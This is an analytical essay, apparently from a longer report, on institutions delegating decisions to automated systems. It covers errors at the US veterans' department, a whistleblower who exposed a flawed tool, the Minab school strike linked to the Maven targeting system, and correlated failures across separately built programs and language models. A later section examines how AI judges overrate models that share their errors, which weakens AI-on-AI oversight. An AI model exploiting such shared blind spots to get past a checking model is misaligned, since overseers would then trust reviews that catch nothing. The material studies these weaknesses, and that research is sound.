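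To count an automated system's mistakes, an institution must first know that it uses the system, which is less common than one might expect. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) reports that state officials found six high-risk automated systems in use, a year after reporting none. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the US tax agency has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them.

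### Veterans' claims

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is a useful test case because it is large, it has used automation for years, and many outsiders check its work. It provided over $195 billion in disability compensation to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

Its main tool for these claims, Automated Decision Support, searches a veteran's file and other federal records for key evidence and compiles a summary sheet for the employee who decides the disability rating. The War Horse, a newsroom that covers the military, reported in May 2026 that the tool was part of a $485 million contract with IBM and covered more than 170 diagnostic codes. A summary is appealing because some files run to thousands of pages and include notes handwritten during the Vietnam War.

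The average wait at the department fell from about five months at the beginning of 2025 to under three by spring 2026. Its backlog of claims pending for at least 125 days fell from more than 400,000 in March 2024 to around 70,000 in August 2026, according to NOTUS's *The VA’s Race to Shrink Its Backlog Is Leading to ‘Egregious’ Mistakes* (2026).

Staff are less happy with the quality. In November 2026, *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar* (Hogan, 2026) reported that employees said an automated tool for speeding up claims review makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. Jason Anderson, a former claims rater, told The War Horse that Automated Decision Support was "really hit or miss". It let him process more claims, but he often had to find what it had missed or fix an error. A lawyer at the appeals board told NOTUS that the board was receiving more cases with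 very basic mistakes. *AI won’t replace human claims processors, VA officials say* (Robles, 2026) reports that Nikki Budzinski, a member of Congress, had also heard from employees that the claims technology was producing incorrect information.

The department replies that its accuracy is rising, and its published figures support this. About 83% of claims are free of errors, up from a low of around 79% in 2024. Accuracy on individual medical issues is about 94%, still below the 98% target that the department has missed for more than a decade. The two figures are compatible, since a claim with three issues would be entirely right about 83% of the time if each issue had an independent 94% chance of being right. VA officials also say that appeals have held steady at around 11% of decisions and that trained employees decide disability claims.

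Staff can see many more mistakes even as the error rate falls. If an office decides a quarter more claims while its error rate drops from 21% to 17%, it produces about as many flawed decisions as before. If those decisions reach the appeals board faster, the people there will reasonably feel that errors are rising sharply. The official rate may also be too low. Lisa Van Haeren, who directs audits and evaluations for the inspector general, told NOTUS that the department uses a limited checklist to identify errors and that her auditors find a higher rate than the department does.

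These figures don't show how much of the problem comes from the tool. VA hired some 10,000 claims processors between 2021 and 2024, many of whom needed training, and later lost 2,400. It imposed mandatory overtime and made its production targets harder to meet. Accuracy by issue was closer to 97% in spring 2022, before most of this happened. Inexperience and hurry could therefore explain most of the decline since then, and the tool might even have made it smaller. A proper comparison would assign similar claims at random to raters with and without the summary, under the same quota, and have the inspector general's auditors check the results.

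### From a summary to a decision

VA has fully automated some payments to the families of dead veterans. Its system scans documents such as death certificates, extracts data and applies fixed rules. If the rules are satisfied, it grants the benefit, authorises the payment and generates the letter without human involvement. If they are not, the claim goes to an employee. The system is much simpler than a language model, but it is disembodied and certainly lacks common sense.

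The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) covers about 8,100 grants made in the year to August 2024. The evidence supported most of them, but in at least 8,000 the decision or the letter had a legal or procedural defect, usually because it did not list the evidence or the findings in the family's favour. At least 2% of the grants involved improper payments, totalling at least $2.7 million. In some of those cases, nothing in the medical evidence connected the death to military service.

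The system mostly succeeds at getting money to widows quickly, but it failed almost every time if an official decision must also give reasons that people can check. The inspector general notes that the automation cannot identify when a case needs a fuller explanation. Recognizing such cases takes a fairly small amount of common sense, which an experienced clerk would have.

The department had an early warning in April 2020, when an analyst reported through its defect-tracking system that the automated decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. The responsible office took no action and closed the report the same month. The checklist for reviewing automated decisions was also less demanding than the one for human decisions. It covered whether the automation had extracted the data correctly and whether the grant was right, but omitted most of the legal requirements for the letter.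 Families are also unlikely to appeal errors in their favour.

The department's response to the inspector general is harder to reconcile with the self-limiting argument. Auditors briefed the department in March 2025. That month it removed from its manual the requirement for long explanations, which nearly all the automated decisions had broken. Two months later it announced an expansion of the automation. When the auditors looked at 20 decisions from that autumn, they found similar errors. There was some case for removing the requirement, since human staff often wrote short explanations too and the auditors agreed that these may be appropriate in many cases. Still, it is easier for an institution to change what counts as a failure than to fix the system.

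Congress wasn't in a good position to object. The PACT Act, a 2022 law that extended benefits to veterans exposed to toxic substances, required VA to explain how its plans would reflect the principle that automation "should not be end-to-end". The inspector general found that the plan did not disclose that some death benefits were automated end to end. In 2026 a VA technology official, Robert Orifici, told lawmakers that every disability claim is decided by a trained employee, "not by AI or automation", U.S. Medicine reports. This could be true, since a death benefit is not a disability claim, but a listener could easily have concluded that VA never fully automates decisions for veterans' families.

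### When institutions pull back

Some institutions do withdraw poor systems. An older VA tool, the Claims Attributes API, was supposed to shorten claim processing by three to five days. According to *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026), a technologist on a fellowship at the department analyzed 716,000 claims and found that the tool slowed them by five days on average, and complicated ones by nine weeks. The department put the tool back into production in a new version with the same underlying classifier, and he complained to the chief technology officer. In July 2021, about four months after his first warning, the department withdrew the tool because it probably did not reduce waiting times.

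It also removed him. In September 2026 a federal appeals court revived his whistleblower case, holding that his allegations were detailed enough to proceed, but it has not decided whether the department retaliated against him. The withdrawal that the self-limiting argument predicts did happen here, but other employees will have noticed his removal. If the people who find failures lose their jobs, the next failure will probably take longer to come out.

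Businesses provide clearer reversals. In August 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia abandoned a plan to cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot. The bank had said the bot was reducing calls, but the staff union said calls were rising and team leaders were having to answer phones. The bank admitted that its assessment of the jobs had been wrong. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had boasted that its AI assistant did the work of 700 people. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. Both cases are better described as moves down the ladder than as withdrawals, because Klarna kept its assistant and the bank reversed the job cuts without giving up on automation.

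A VA spokesman told The War Horse that the department had indefinitely paused Smart Ratings Recommendation, a tool that would have proposed a disability rating for an employee to approve. He gave no reason, and the tool had never gone into use, so this is at most evidence that institutions sometimes hesitate before delegating more.

In the cases with a known reason, the failure affected something that managers already cared about. The Claims Attributes API was supposed to save days of work but added days instead. The bank still needed people to answer the phones. By contrast, the defective letters to bereaved families did not slow anything down or cost the department much money. A handful of cases that reached the news can't establish a rule, but they suggest that incompetence is self-limiting mainly when it worsens the number used to justify buying the system.

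### Why a poor system stays

Institutions most often delegate to these systems, despite their flaws, because hiring enough people takes years and money. A department with 400,000 late claims can instead use automation to help each employee work faster. Lawmakers add to the pressure. The PACT Act called for adopting automated decision support while warning against automating everything, and *Automating The Backlog* (2025) describes a bill that would direct VA to expand automatic processing.

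The gains are also easier to measure than the errors. GovCIO Media's *VA Uses Automation, AI to Process Record Benefits Claims* reports that a senior official told Congress about a record 3 million claims in a year and a 42% fall in completion times. The 42% figure doesn't include the time a veteran spends appealing a wrong denial. According to employees who spoke to NOTUS, an appeal resets the clock to zero, so a hasty denial makes the backlog look smaller. The department denied 35% of claims in fiscal year 2024 and 39% in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026. The mix of claims may have changed, so the rise doesn't prove that the department denies claims for the sake of speed, but a manager who looked only at the backlog would have no reason to investigate.

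Individual employees face the same incentive more sharply. VA staff who miss their production targets can be put on an improvement plan that leads to dismissal. A specialist checks three to five of each rater's claims a month. If a rater decides 80 claims in a month and the specialist checks four, a mistake in any one claim has a one in twenty chance of being checked, whereas a missed target is certain to be noticed. Derek Debus, a lawyer who represents veterans, told NOTUS that some staff therefore have an incentive to think "AI said it's good, I'll just click approve". Even conscientious raters would have this incentive, but Debus works outside the department, and how often staff give in to it is unknown.

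Having a human in the process also makes it easier to shift blame. Management can say that a trained employee made the decision, the employee can say that the summary left out the evidence, and the vendor can say that its product only summarises. Each statement may be true, and a wrong decision may then appear in nobody's records as a failure of the system, which weakens the case for withdrawing it.

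Contracts, imitation and competition also keep institutions delegating. A department that has signed a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars has to admit an expensive mistake to leave it, and may no longer employ enough people to do the work by hand. When other institutions use similar systems, a system can look normal even if its record is poor. The War Horse notes that a tool proposing disability ratings would have brought VA closer to private health insurers, which critics already attack for using AI to approve or deny treatment. Competition can also make whole sectors delegate more than any one member wants, which can contribute to a gradual loss of human influence.

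Disabled American Veterans, which represents claimants, asked for an investigation of how VA calculates its error rate. Its national service director, Scott Hope, told Task & Purpose that he still supports automation for faster, rules-based claims, provided that human oversight is strong enough to spot errors. His position is sensible, but the pressures that lead a department to automate also leave its staff less time for oversight.

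### The Minab strike and the final human decision

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. In the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. A UN mission counted 157. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines data from satellites, drones and intelligence reports to identify possible targets.

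Press reports citing US officials attribute the Minab school strike to the United States and blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, says the basic problem was that the site had changed but the military's record of it had not been properly updated. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

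Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (*Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes a human made the final call. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the public doesn't know what the person who approved the strike saw, how long they had, or what the warnings contained.

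If Petraeus is right, we know who signed, but very little about how much of the decision was delegated. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though reviewers may have spent longer on each if many teams worked at once. Steven Feldstein, a former US official who studies technology and conflict, told Newsweek that operators have very little time to review the intelligence. More time might not have helped much either if the reviewer had only the record the system used, since an old file stays out of date however carefully someone reads it. To make a real decision, the reviewer would have needed an independent way to check the site, such as a recent image, and the practical freedom to delay the strike.

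The case is a poor example of a machine failing for lack of grounding because, on the published account, the main fault was that the record was wrong about what was there. Humans have made mistakes of this kind without AI. In 1988 the crew of an American warship, the USS *Vincennes*, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Common sense might still have helped in Minab if it had led somebody to ask how old the record was. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that such harm often comes from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and that AI which copies current military tasks can speed this up. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the answer afterwards, whether a human or a machine gives it.

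The self-limiting argument implies that a failure as terrible and public as the strike would make an institution hesitate. In March, the month after the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a formal "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding. Hudson (2026), in *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, observes that no rule requires a pause or an independent audit after grave civilian harm. The timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because the decision may have been in preparation long before the strike and investigators may yet clear the software. But an institution that expands a system during an inquiry, and waits for the findings before reconsidering it, will learn about a failure when it is hardest to act on.

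### Destroying institutions, compared with what?

Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey, law professors at Boston University, think delegation would be a problem even if the systems did not make the mistakes discussed so far. In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions" such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, summarises their view as being that the damage in most instances comes from AI that is working exactly as intended.

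Hartzog and Silbey start from what an institution is. Besides producing judgments, a court passes knowledge from older lawyers to younger ones, gives people roles that make them answerable for what they do, and creates moments when somebody can object. They argue that AI damages these features in three ways. It erodes expertise, because people who hand over the thinking stop acquiring the skill. It short-circuits decisions by removing the points at which people would have reflected or disagreed. It also isolates people from each other, so that they lose the habit of working within shared rules.

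The second of these fits the evidence from VA quite well. A claims rater who opens the file can notice that a letter describes the wrong veteran. If she only approves a summary, the department loses that chance, even when the summary is correct. This loss does not depend on whether the system has common sense. A perfectly grounded program would remove the same chance to disagree, and its better record would give the department more reason to accept that.

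But the paper's conclusion is much too sweeping for the evidence. Hartzog and Silbey claim in the abstract that AI systems extinguish the valuable features of institutions "at every turn". Yet the roles and checks they admire survived years of automation at VA, where an analyst reported the defect, auditors measured it, a technologist tested a tool on 716,000 claims, and a court heard his complaint. These checks worked slowly, and the department ignored some of the findings.

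Andrew Perlman, the dean of Suffolk University Law School, replied in January 2026 by asking what AI destroys institutions compared with. The law professor Paul Horwitz sets out the exchange in a review for Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars discuss recent work. Perlman objects that Hartzog and Silbey describe institutions as they are supposed to function and then compare AI with the ideal. Someone who can't afford a lawyer isn't choosing between a flawed chatbot and a good lawyer, but between the chatbot and nothing. He recommends looking at real institutions and sorting the useful applications from the harmful ones. (He also disclosed that Claude had been a great help in drafting the text, though nearly all the points were his own, which is a fair attempt to say how far up the ladder he had let it go.)

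Perlman's question is the right one to ask about any particular tool. For a veteran in 2024, the alternative to an imperfect summary was often waiting in a queue of 400,000. Horwitz thinks the question is somewhat beside the point, because Hartzog and Silbey's real subject is the norms that give institutions their purpose. He suggests that their position amounts to a precautionary principle: we should avoid a catastrophic and irreversible loss even if an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours taking the risk. He also doubts that AI started the problem, since people were losing respect for institutional roles well before it arrived.

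Delegation complicates Perlman's comparison because it changes the alternative. In the first year, a department can compare the program with experienced staff who did the work without it. If the department then lets those people go and trains their successors to approve summaries, a few years later it will be comparing the program with people who have never decided a claim from the full file. The program will look better each time, even if it has not improved.

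## Correlated failure: when many decision-makers err on the same cases

A loan applicant whom one bank wrongly turns down can try another, and a claimant can ask a second official to read the file. How much this helps depends on how often the second decision-maker repeats the first one's mistake. Suppose two banks each reject 2% of good applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will reject only one good applicant in 2,500. If they use the same program, both may reject the same one in 50.

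*Correlated failures* occur together more often than independent failures would. One cause is *monoculture*, in which many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that make similar errors. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a region's whole harvest if its farmers all plant the same variety of a crop.

### Where shared mistakes come from

The most obvious source of correlated failure is a shared model. If forty agencies buy the same claims program and it misreads a certain kind of hospital letter, all forty will make the same error. Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, notes that copies of a model are redundant but have the same defects, a pattern reliability engineers call common-mode failure.

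Language models generate text partly at random, so two copies of a model can give different answers to the same question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. After it subtracted a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors in separate runs were practically unrelated. Averaging many runs of one model therefore cancels out the random error but leaves the model's bias on that question.

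Different models can also make the same mistakes because developers build them in similar ways. Companies use much of the same training text and similar designs, and sometimes train one model on the output of another. If a widely copied web page gives the wrong dose of a drug, models from rival companies may all repeat the error.

Finally, some cases may be hard for every model, as the concession predicts. If all disembodied systems lack grounded common sense, but only a few cases require it, the lack will not show in ordinary work. In the cases that do require it, every model has to fall back on what is usually right, so each is likely to be wrong. Several unrelated claims programs might then all stop the payments of the man who missed his interview because he was having surgery. An agency can avoid a shared model by changing vendors, but no vendor could sell it a program with grounded common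 sense.

This prediction depends on common sense mattering more in some cases than in others. If lacking it made systems slightly worse in every case, and by the same amount, two separately built systems would fail together no more often than chance would predict. This follows from a result in probability theory that came from the study of flight software.

### Why separately built systems fail together

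In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable through *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote. The case for it assumed that the versions would fail independently, and Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out when that would be true.

Let *t(x)* be the chance that a randomly chosen system fails on case *x*, so harder cases have a higher *t*. A single system's failure rate over all incoming cases is E[*t*], the mean of *t*.

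Now choose two systems separately. On any given case, the choice of the first has no influence on the choice of the second, so the chance that both fail on it is *t(x)* × *t(x)*. Averaged over all cases, this is E[*t*²]. The variance of *t*, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread, is by definition E[*t*²] − E[*t*]². Rearranging gives:

P(both fail) = E[*t*]² + Var(*t*)

The first term is the joint failure rate we would see if the programs failed independently. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every case is equally hard. So if some cases are harder than others, the programs will tend to fail together even when the teams work in complete isolation.

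Suppose the probability of failure, *t*, is 0.4 on 5% of cases and zero on the rest. The mean failure rate is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. Two systems both fail on 0.05 × 0.4², or 0.8%, of cases, twenty times the 0.04% expected if their failures were independent. When the first system fails, the second also fails 40% of the time, because the first fails only on the hard cases.

| Second system, also wrong on 2% of cases | Both fail | Chance that the second fails when the first has |
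|---|---|---|
| Its errors are independent of the first system's | 0.04% | 2% |
| Separately built, with the same hard cases | 0.8% | 40% |
| An exact copy that always gives the same answers | 2% | 100% |

A majority vote among three of these systems would hardly help. On a hard case, at least two of the three fail 35% of the time, so the overall failure rate falls only from 2% to 1.76%. If the systems failed independently, it would fall to about 0.12%. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, it took seventeen versions to reach the reliability that five would have achieved if they failed independently.

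Majority voting raises the error rate on cases where *t* is above one half. The car wash question was one such case, since 42 of the 53 models in Opper's first test answered it wrong. A single model drawn at random from the 53 is wrong 79% of the time, while a majority of three is wrong about 89% of the time.

The theorem assumes that the choice of one system doesn't influence the choice of the other. But in practice, agencies copy each other's purchases and developers copy each other's models, so the formula probably understates how often their systems fail together.

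### Twenty-seven programs and a missile

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. All worked from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the experimenters ran it on a million more and checked its answers against those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

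Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, and eight failed on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, there would have been about 127 tests with multiple failures, according to a calculation in *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

The shared mistakes occurred at both universities and tended to be subtle. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked for only one of these. About half of all faults occurred in two or more programs.

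Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody, and that testing may remove the mistakes peculiar to one programmer but leave the common ones. They limited their conclusion to this one problem and did not think it showed that N-version programming never works.

The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism that Eckhardt and Lee described, but not for embodiment theory, because all 27 programmers had bodies. A weak grasp of geometry can lead decision-makers to make the same errors as easily as a lack of bodily experience can.

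In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 entry tests. In the million-test run, at least two programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Most of the failures came from two conditions about whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, and it appeared in all three programming languages.

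Voting still helped on average. The mean number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and two sound programs can always outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times, about as often as a typical faulty program by itself. So voting worked well against a single bad program but did very little about a misunderstanding shared by two members of a group.

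### Fifty offices

Correlation does not change the average number of failures. Suppose 50 benefits offices each have a 2% chance per year of a systematic fault, such as an update that makes the claims program misread a form. The expected number of offices with a fault is 50 × 0.02 = 1 per year, whether or not the faults are correlated.

Sharing a model changes how the faults are spread over the years. If the offices use unrelated programs, 36% of years pass without a fault in any office, and the chance that all 50 fail together is negligible. If they share one model and the fault is in the model, 98% of years pass without a fault, and in the other 2% all 50 offices fail at once.

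The shared model will usually look better to anyone who judges by experience. It has an 82% chance of running for a decade without a fault, whereas at least one of the unrelated programs has a fault in nearly two years out of three. A minister comparing the two after five years would probably conclude that the shared model was the safer purchase.

Whether this conclusion is wrong depends on what happens after a fault. Suppose the region has one team of experienced staff who can run any two offices by hand. With unrelated programs, more than two offices fail in only about 8% of years, and an average of 0.1 offices per year are left without cover. With a shared model, the team covers two offices in a year when the model fails and leaves 48 without cover, which averages 0.96 per year over all years. The average number of faults is the same, but almost ten times as many offices go without cover,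 because planners assumed that the offices would not all need the team in the same week.

Correlation also matters when people rely on a second office to correct the first. A rehearing in a neighbouring district is valuable as long as that district's program does not have the same fault. If all 50 offices share a model, a claimant can go to every one of them and get the same wrong answer.

Correlation matters much less when each office can recover by itself and the losses simply add up. If the fault puts the wrong opening hours on a letter, 50 offices sending out corrections in one year is no worse than one office doing so every year for 50 years. A shared model also has advantages here, since one repair fixes the fault in every office and the vendor can test one program more thoroughly than 50. If sharing cut the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, a government could reasonably accept the correlation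 for parking permits and still refuse it for payments that people need to buy food.

### How alike are the mistakes of language models?

Institutions that want to avoid monoculture can buy models from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much difference this makes. They took the answers of 349 models to about 12,000 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to about 14,000 from another, Helm. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions.

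On the Helm leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but only by about two to seven percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers controlled for shared company and, where known, shared design. An institution that adds a model from a second company therefore gains much less independence than it might expect.

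The 60% figure is the chance that two models give the *same* wrong answer when *both* are wrong, not the chance that a second model fails when the first has. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures the two separately. For a patient who wants a second opinion, the chance that the second model is also wrong matters most, since a different wrong diagnosis could hurt her too. The chance that both give the same wrong answer matters when somebody treats agreement as evidence of truth. In a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to stop a payment, there is only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree.

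Some apparent shared errors are flaws in the test. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds*, Bradley (2024) found that all 37 models got the same 160 questions wrong on a well-known test of more than 12,000. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. In six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Bradley thinks such flaws are rare in the test as a whole, but they are a reason for caution about questions that every model gets wrong.

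Newer models show the same pattern. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Statistical models that used only the correlations between pairs of language models predicted a little over 2%, so an institution that checked its systems two at a time would underestimate the chance that all of them fail at once. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and Bradley's finding is a reason to check those problems and their official answers. The models all failed together on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions that had no multiple-choice options and so could not be answered correctly by a lucky pick.

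The study of rough numerical estimates gives a hint about why models make similar errors. The average errors of its 15 small models on each question correlated at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others. They should have been if the similarity came mainly from what a single company does in training. The remaining explanations are text that all the companies used and questions that are hard for every model, and the study cannot separate them. Chen did find somewhat more similar errors within families (a correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.46 across families, on a mixed set of questions), but most of the correlation was also present across families.

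These studies tested models on exam questions, mathematics, estimates and résumés, not on grounded common sense. They establish that models from different companies fail on many of the same cases. The concession predicts this, but so does the hypothesis that the companies all trained their models on the same internet data. To tell the two apart, researchers could compare how much models' failures overlap on questions that depend on physical presence and on equally difficult questions that do not.

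### When one model checks another

An agency worried about its claims program might have a second model review the decisions. Researchers call a model in this role an *AI judge*. Developers already use them to grade other models' answers, because human graders are slow and expensive.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether AI judges favour models that resemble them. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so their measure of similarity divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A score of zero means two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy.

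Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models without seeing an answer key. The more a model resembled the judge, the higher its marks, with an average correlation of 0.84. This was partly because accurate models resemble good judges in being right. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct and only 67% of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model did better on questions with known answers (51% against 41%).

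Kim and colleagues explain that when a judge makes the same error as the model it is marking, it marks the wrong answer as correct. It also marks a right answer as wrong if that answer contradicts its own mistaken one. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

A larger panel helps less than its size suggests. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculated that nine AI judges carried as much information as about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would be expected to all err on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that leading judges from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42 on one standard test, about the same as judges within Google's Gemini family. The correlation between these leading judges and judges with freely downloadable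 weights was only 0.07. The downloadable judges were less accurate on that test, so an institution may have to give up some accuracy to get an independent check. On a second test, about the safety of answers, the leading judges had little advantage in accuracy, so the trade-off was small.

In the case of the man in surgery, a second model's approval adds little if both models overlook the same thing. An official who sees two systems agree may feel more confident than she would with one, which makes her less likely to open the file.

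### Worse decisions from a better algorithm

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing goes wrong and the shared algorithm is better than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or buy an algorithm's ranking. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than the staff, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two firms' staff make independent mistakes.

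The theorem requires two conditions. The first, *preference for the first position*, is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is still better, on average, than the second candidate on that list. The second, *preference for weaker competition*, is that the firm choosing second does better on average when the firm choosing first used a less accurate ranking. Under these conditions, however good the human staff are, there is some more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use, whatever the other firm does. Yet both firms would hire better people on average if both relied on their staff than if both used the algorithm.

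Kleinberg and Raghavan give the intuition with a hiring committee that has two posts to fill. After hiring the top candidate on its list, the committee can either take the runner-up or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. When the first condition holds, the new ranking is better on average, even though it is no more accurate, because it does not carry over the mistakes of the first. A firm that chooses second, using the same algorithm as the firm before it, is in the same position as a committee that takes the runner-up.

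Both firms may adopt the algorithm even when they would both do better with their own staff. Suppose the algorithm starts out exactly as accurate as the staff and gradually improves. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own staff, because their ranking is independent of the rival's. Eventually the algorithm becomes accurate enough that the firm does equally well with either. Going back to its staff alone would then make no difference to the firm, but it would do better if its rival went back too, because a less accurate rival leaves better candidates behind. Both firms would therefore gain by going back together. This is still true when the algorithm is slightly more accurate, but a firm that goes back alone then does worse.

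This resembles Braess's paradox in traffic, where a new road can make everybody's journey slower even though each driver is right to take it. It also makes precise the idea that competition can lead a whole sector to delegate more than its members would like. But the theorem shows only that this happens at *some* level of accuracy. If the algorithm is much better than the staff, its accuracy outweighs the loss of independence. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) put a limit on how much total value a similar hiring market can lose, and concluded that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

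Kim and colleagues used their résumé ratings to simulate hiring, with each firm interviewing its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly assigned language model, around 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job, 75% would get none, because all the firms would interview the same quarter. Some of the people rejected everywhere were presumably unsuited to the job, so the 20% figure does not measure how many were wrongly rejected.

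When the simulation let each firm hire only one person, the results were more favourable to monoculture. Applicants who found a job got one higher on their own list of preferences when all the firms used one model, because the favourites turned down many offers and left those places for others. Firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model, as the theory suggests. They did best when they used the latest model from each company, although these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen ones. Hiring is also a special case, because one firm's choice takes a candidate away from the others, whereas a benefits agency is no worse off if another agency has already approved the same claimant.

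### People err together too

One objection is that human officials' errors are not independent either. Officials study the same manuals, attend the same training and share the same prejudices. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes without any AI. If a benefits agency's staff already made correlated errors, a program that also made them might be no worse.

However, language models' forecasting errors seem to be much more correlated than people's. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. It cites earlier work in which the figure for human forecasters was typically between 0.1 and 0.3, though those people answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

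It also matters whether people err on the same cases *as the machines*. Eckhardt and Lee's formula extends easily to two different kinds of decision-maker. If an official fails on case *x* with probability *h(x)*, then on a given case she and the program both fail with probability *t(x)* × *h(x)*, and over all cases the rate is:

P(both fail) = E[*t*] × E[*h*] + Cov(*t*, *h*)

The last term, the covariance, is positive if the same cases are hard for both decision-makers, zero if the difficulties are unrelated, and negative if the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other. The program in the earlier example has a 2% error rate. If a tired clerk is wrong on 6% of cases, for reasons unrelated to which cases are hard for the program, then both are wrong on 0.12% of cases. If the clerk is replaced by a second program with a 2% error rate and the same hard cases as the first, both programs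 are wrong on 0.8% of cases. The clerk is therefore a far better check on the first program, despite making three times as many mistakes as the second.

If the concession is true, it strengthens the case for keeping the clerk, because the cases the machines get wrong should be ones that people find easy. She can still be wrong, since more than a quarter of the people who answered the car wash question also got it wrong, and she is a check only if she judges the case for herself.

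### Better models with shared errors

The other main objection is that correlation is a poor thing to worry about while accuracy is improving. Two excellent models with the same few faults may well fail together less often than two mediocre models with different ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, provide a formula for this comparison. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

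P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

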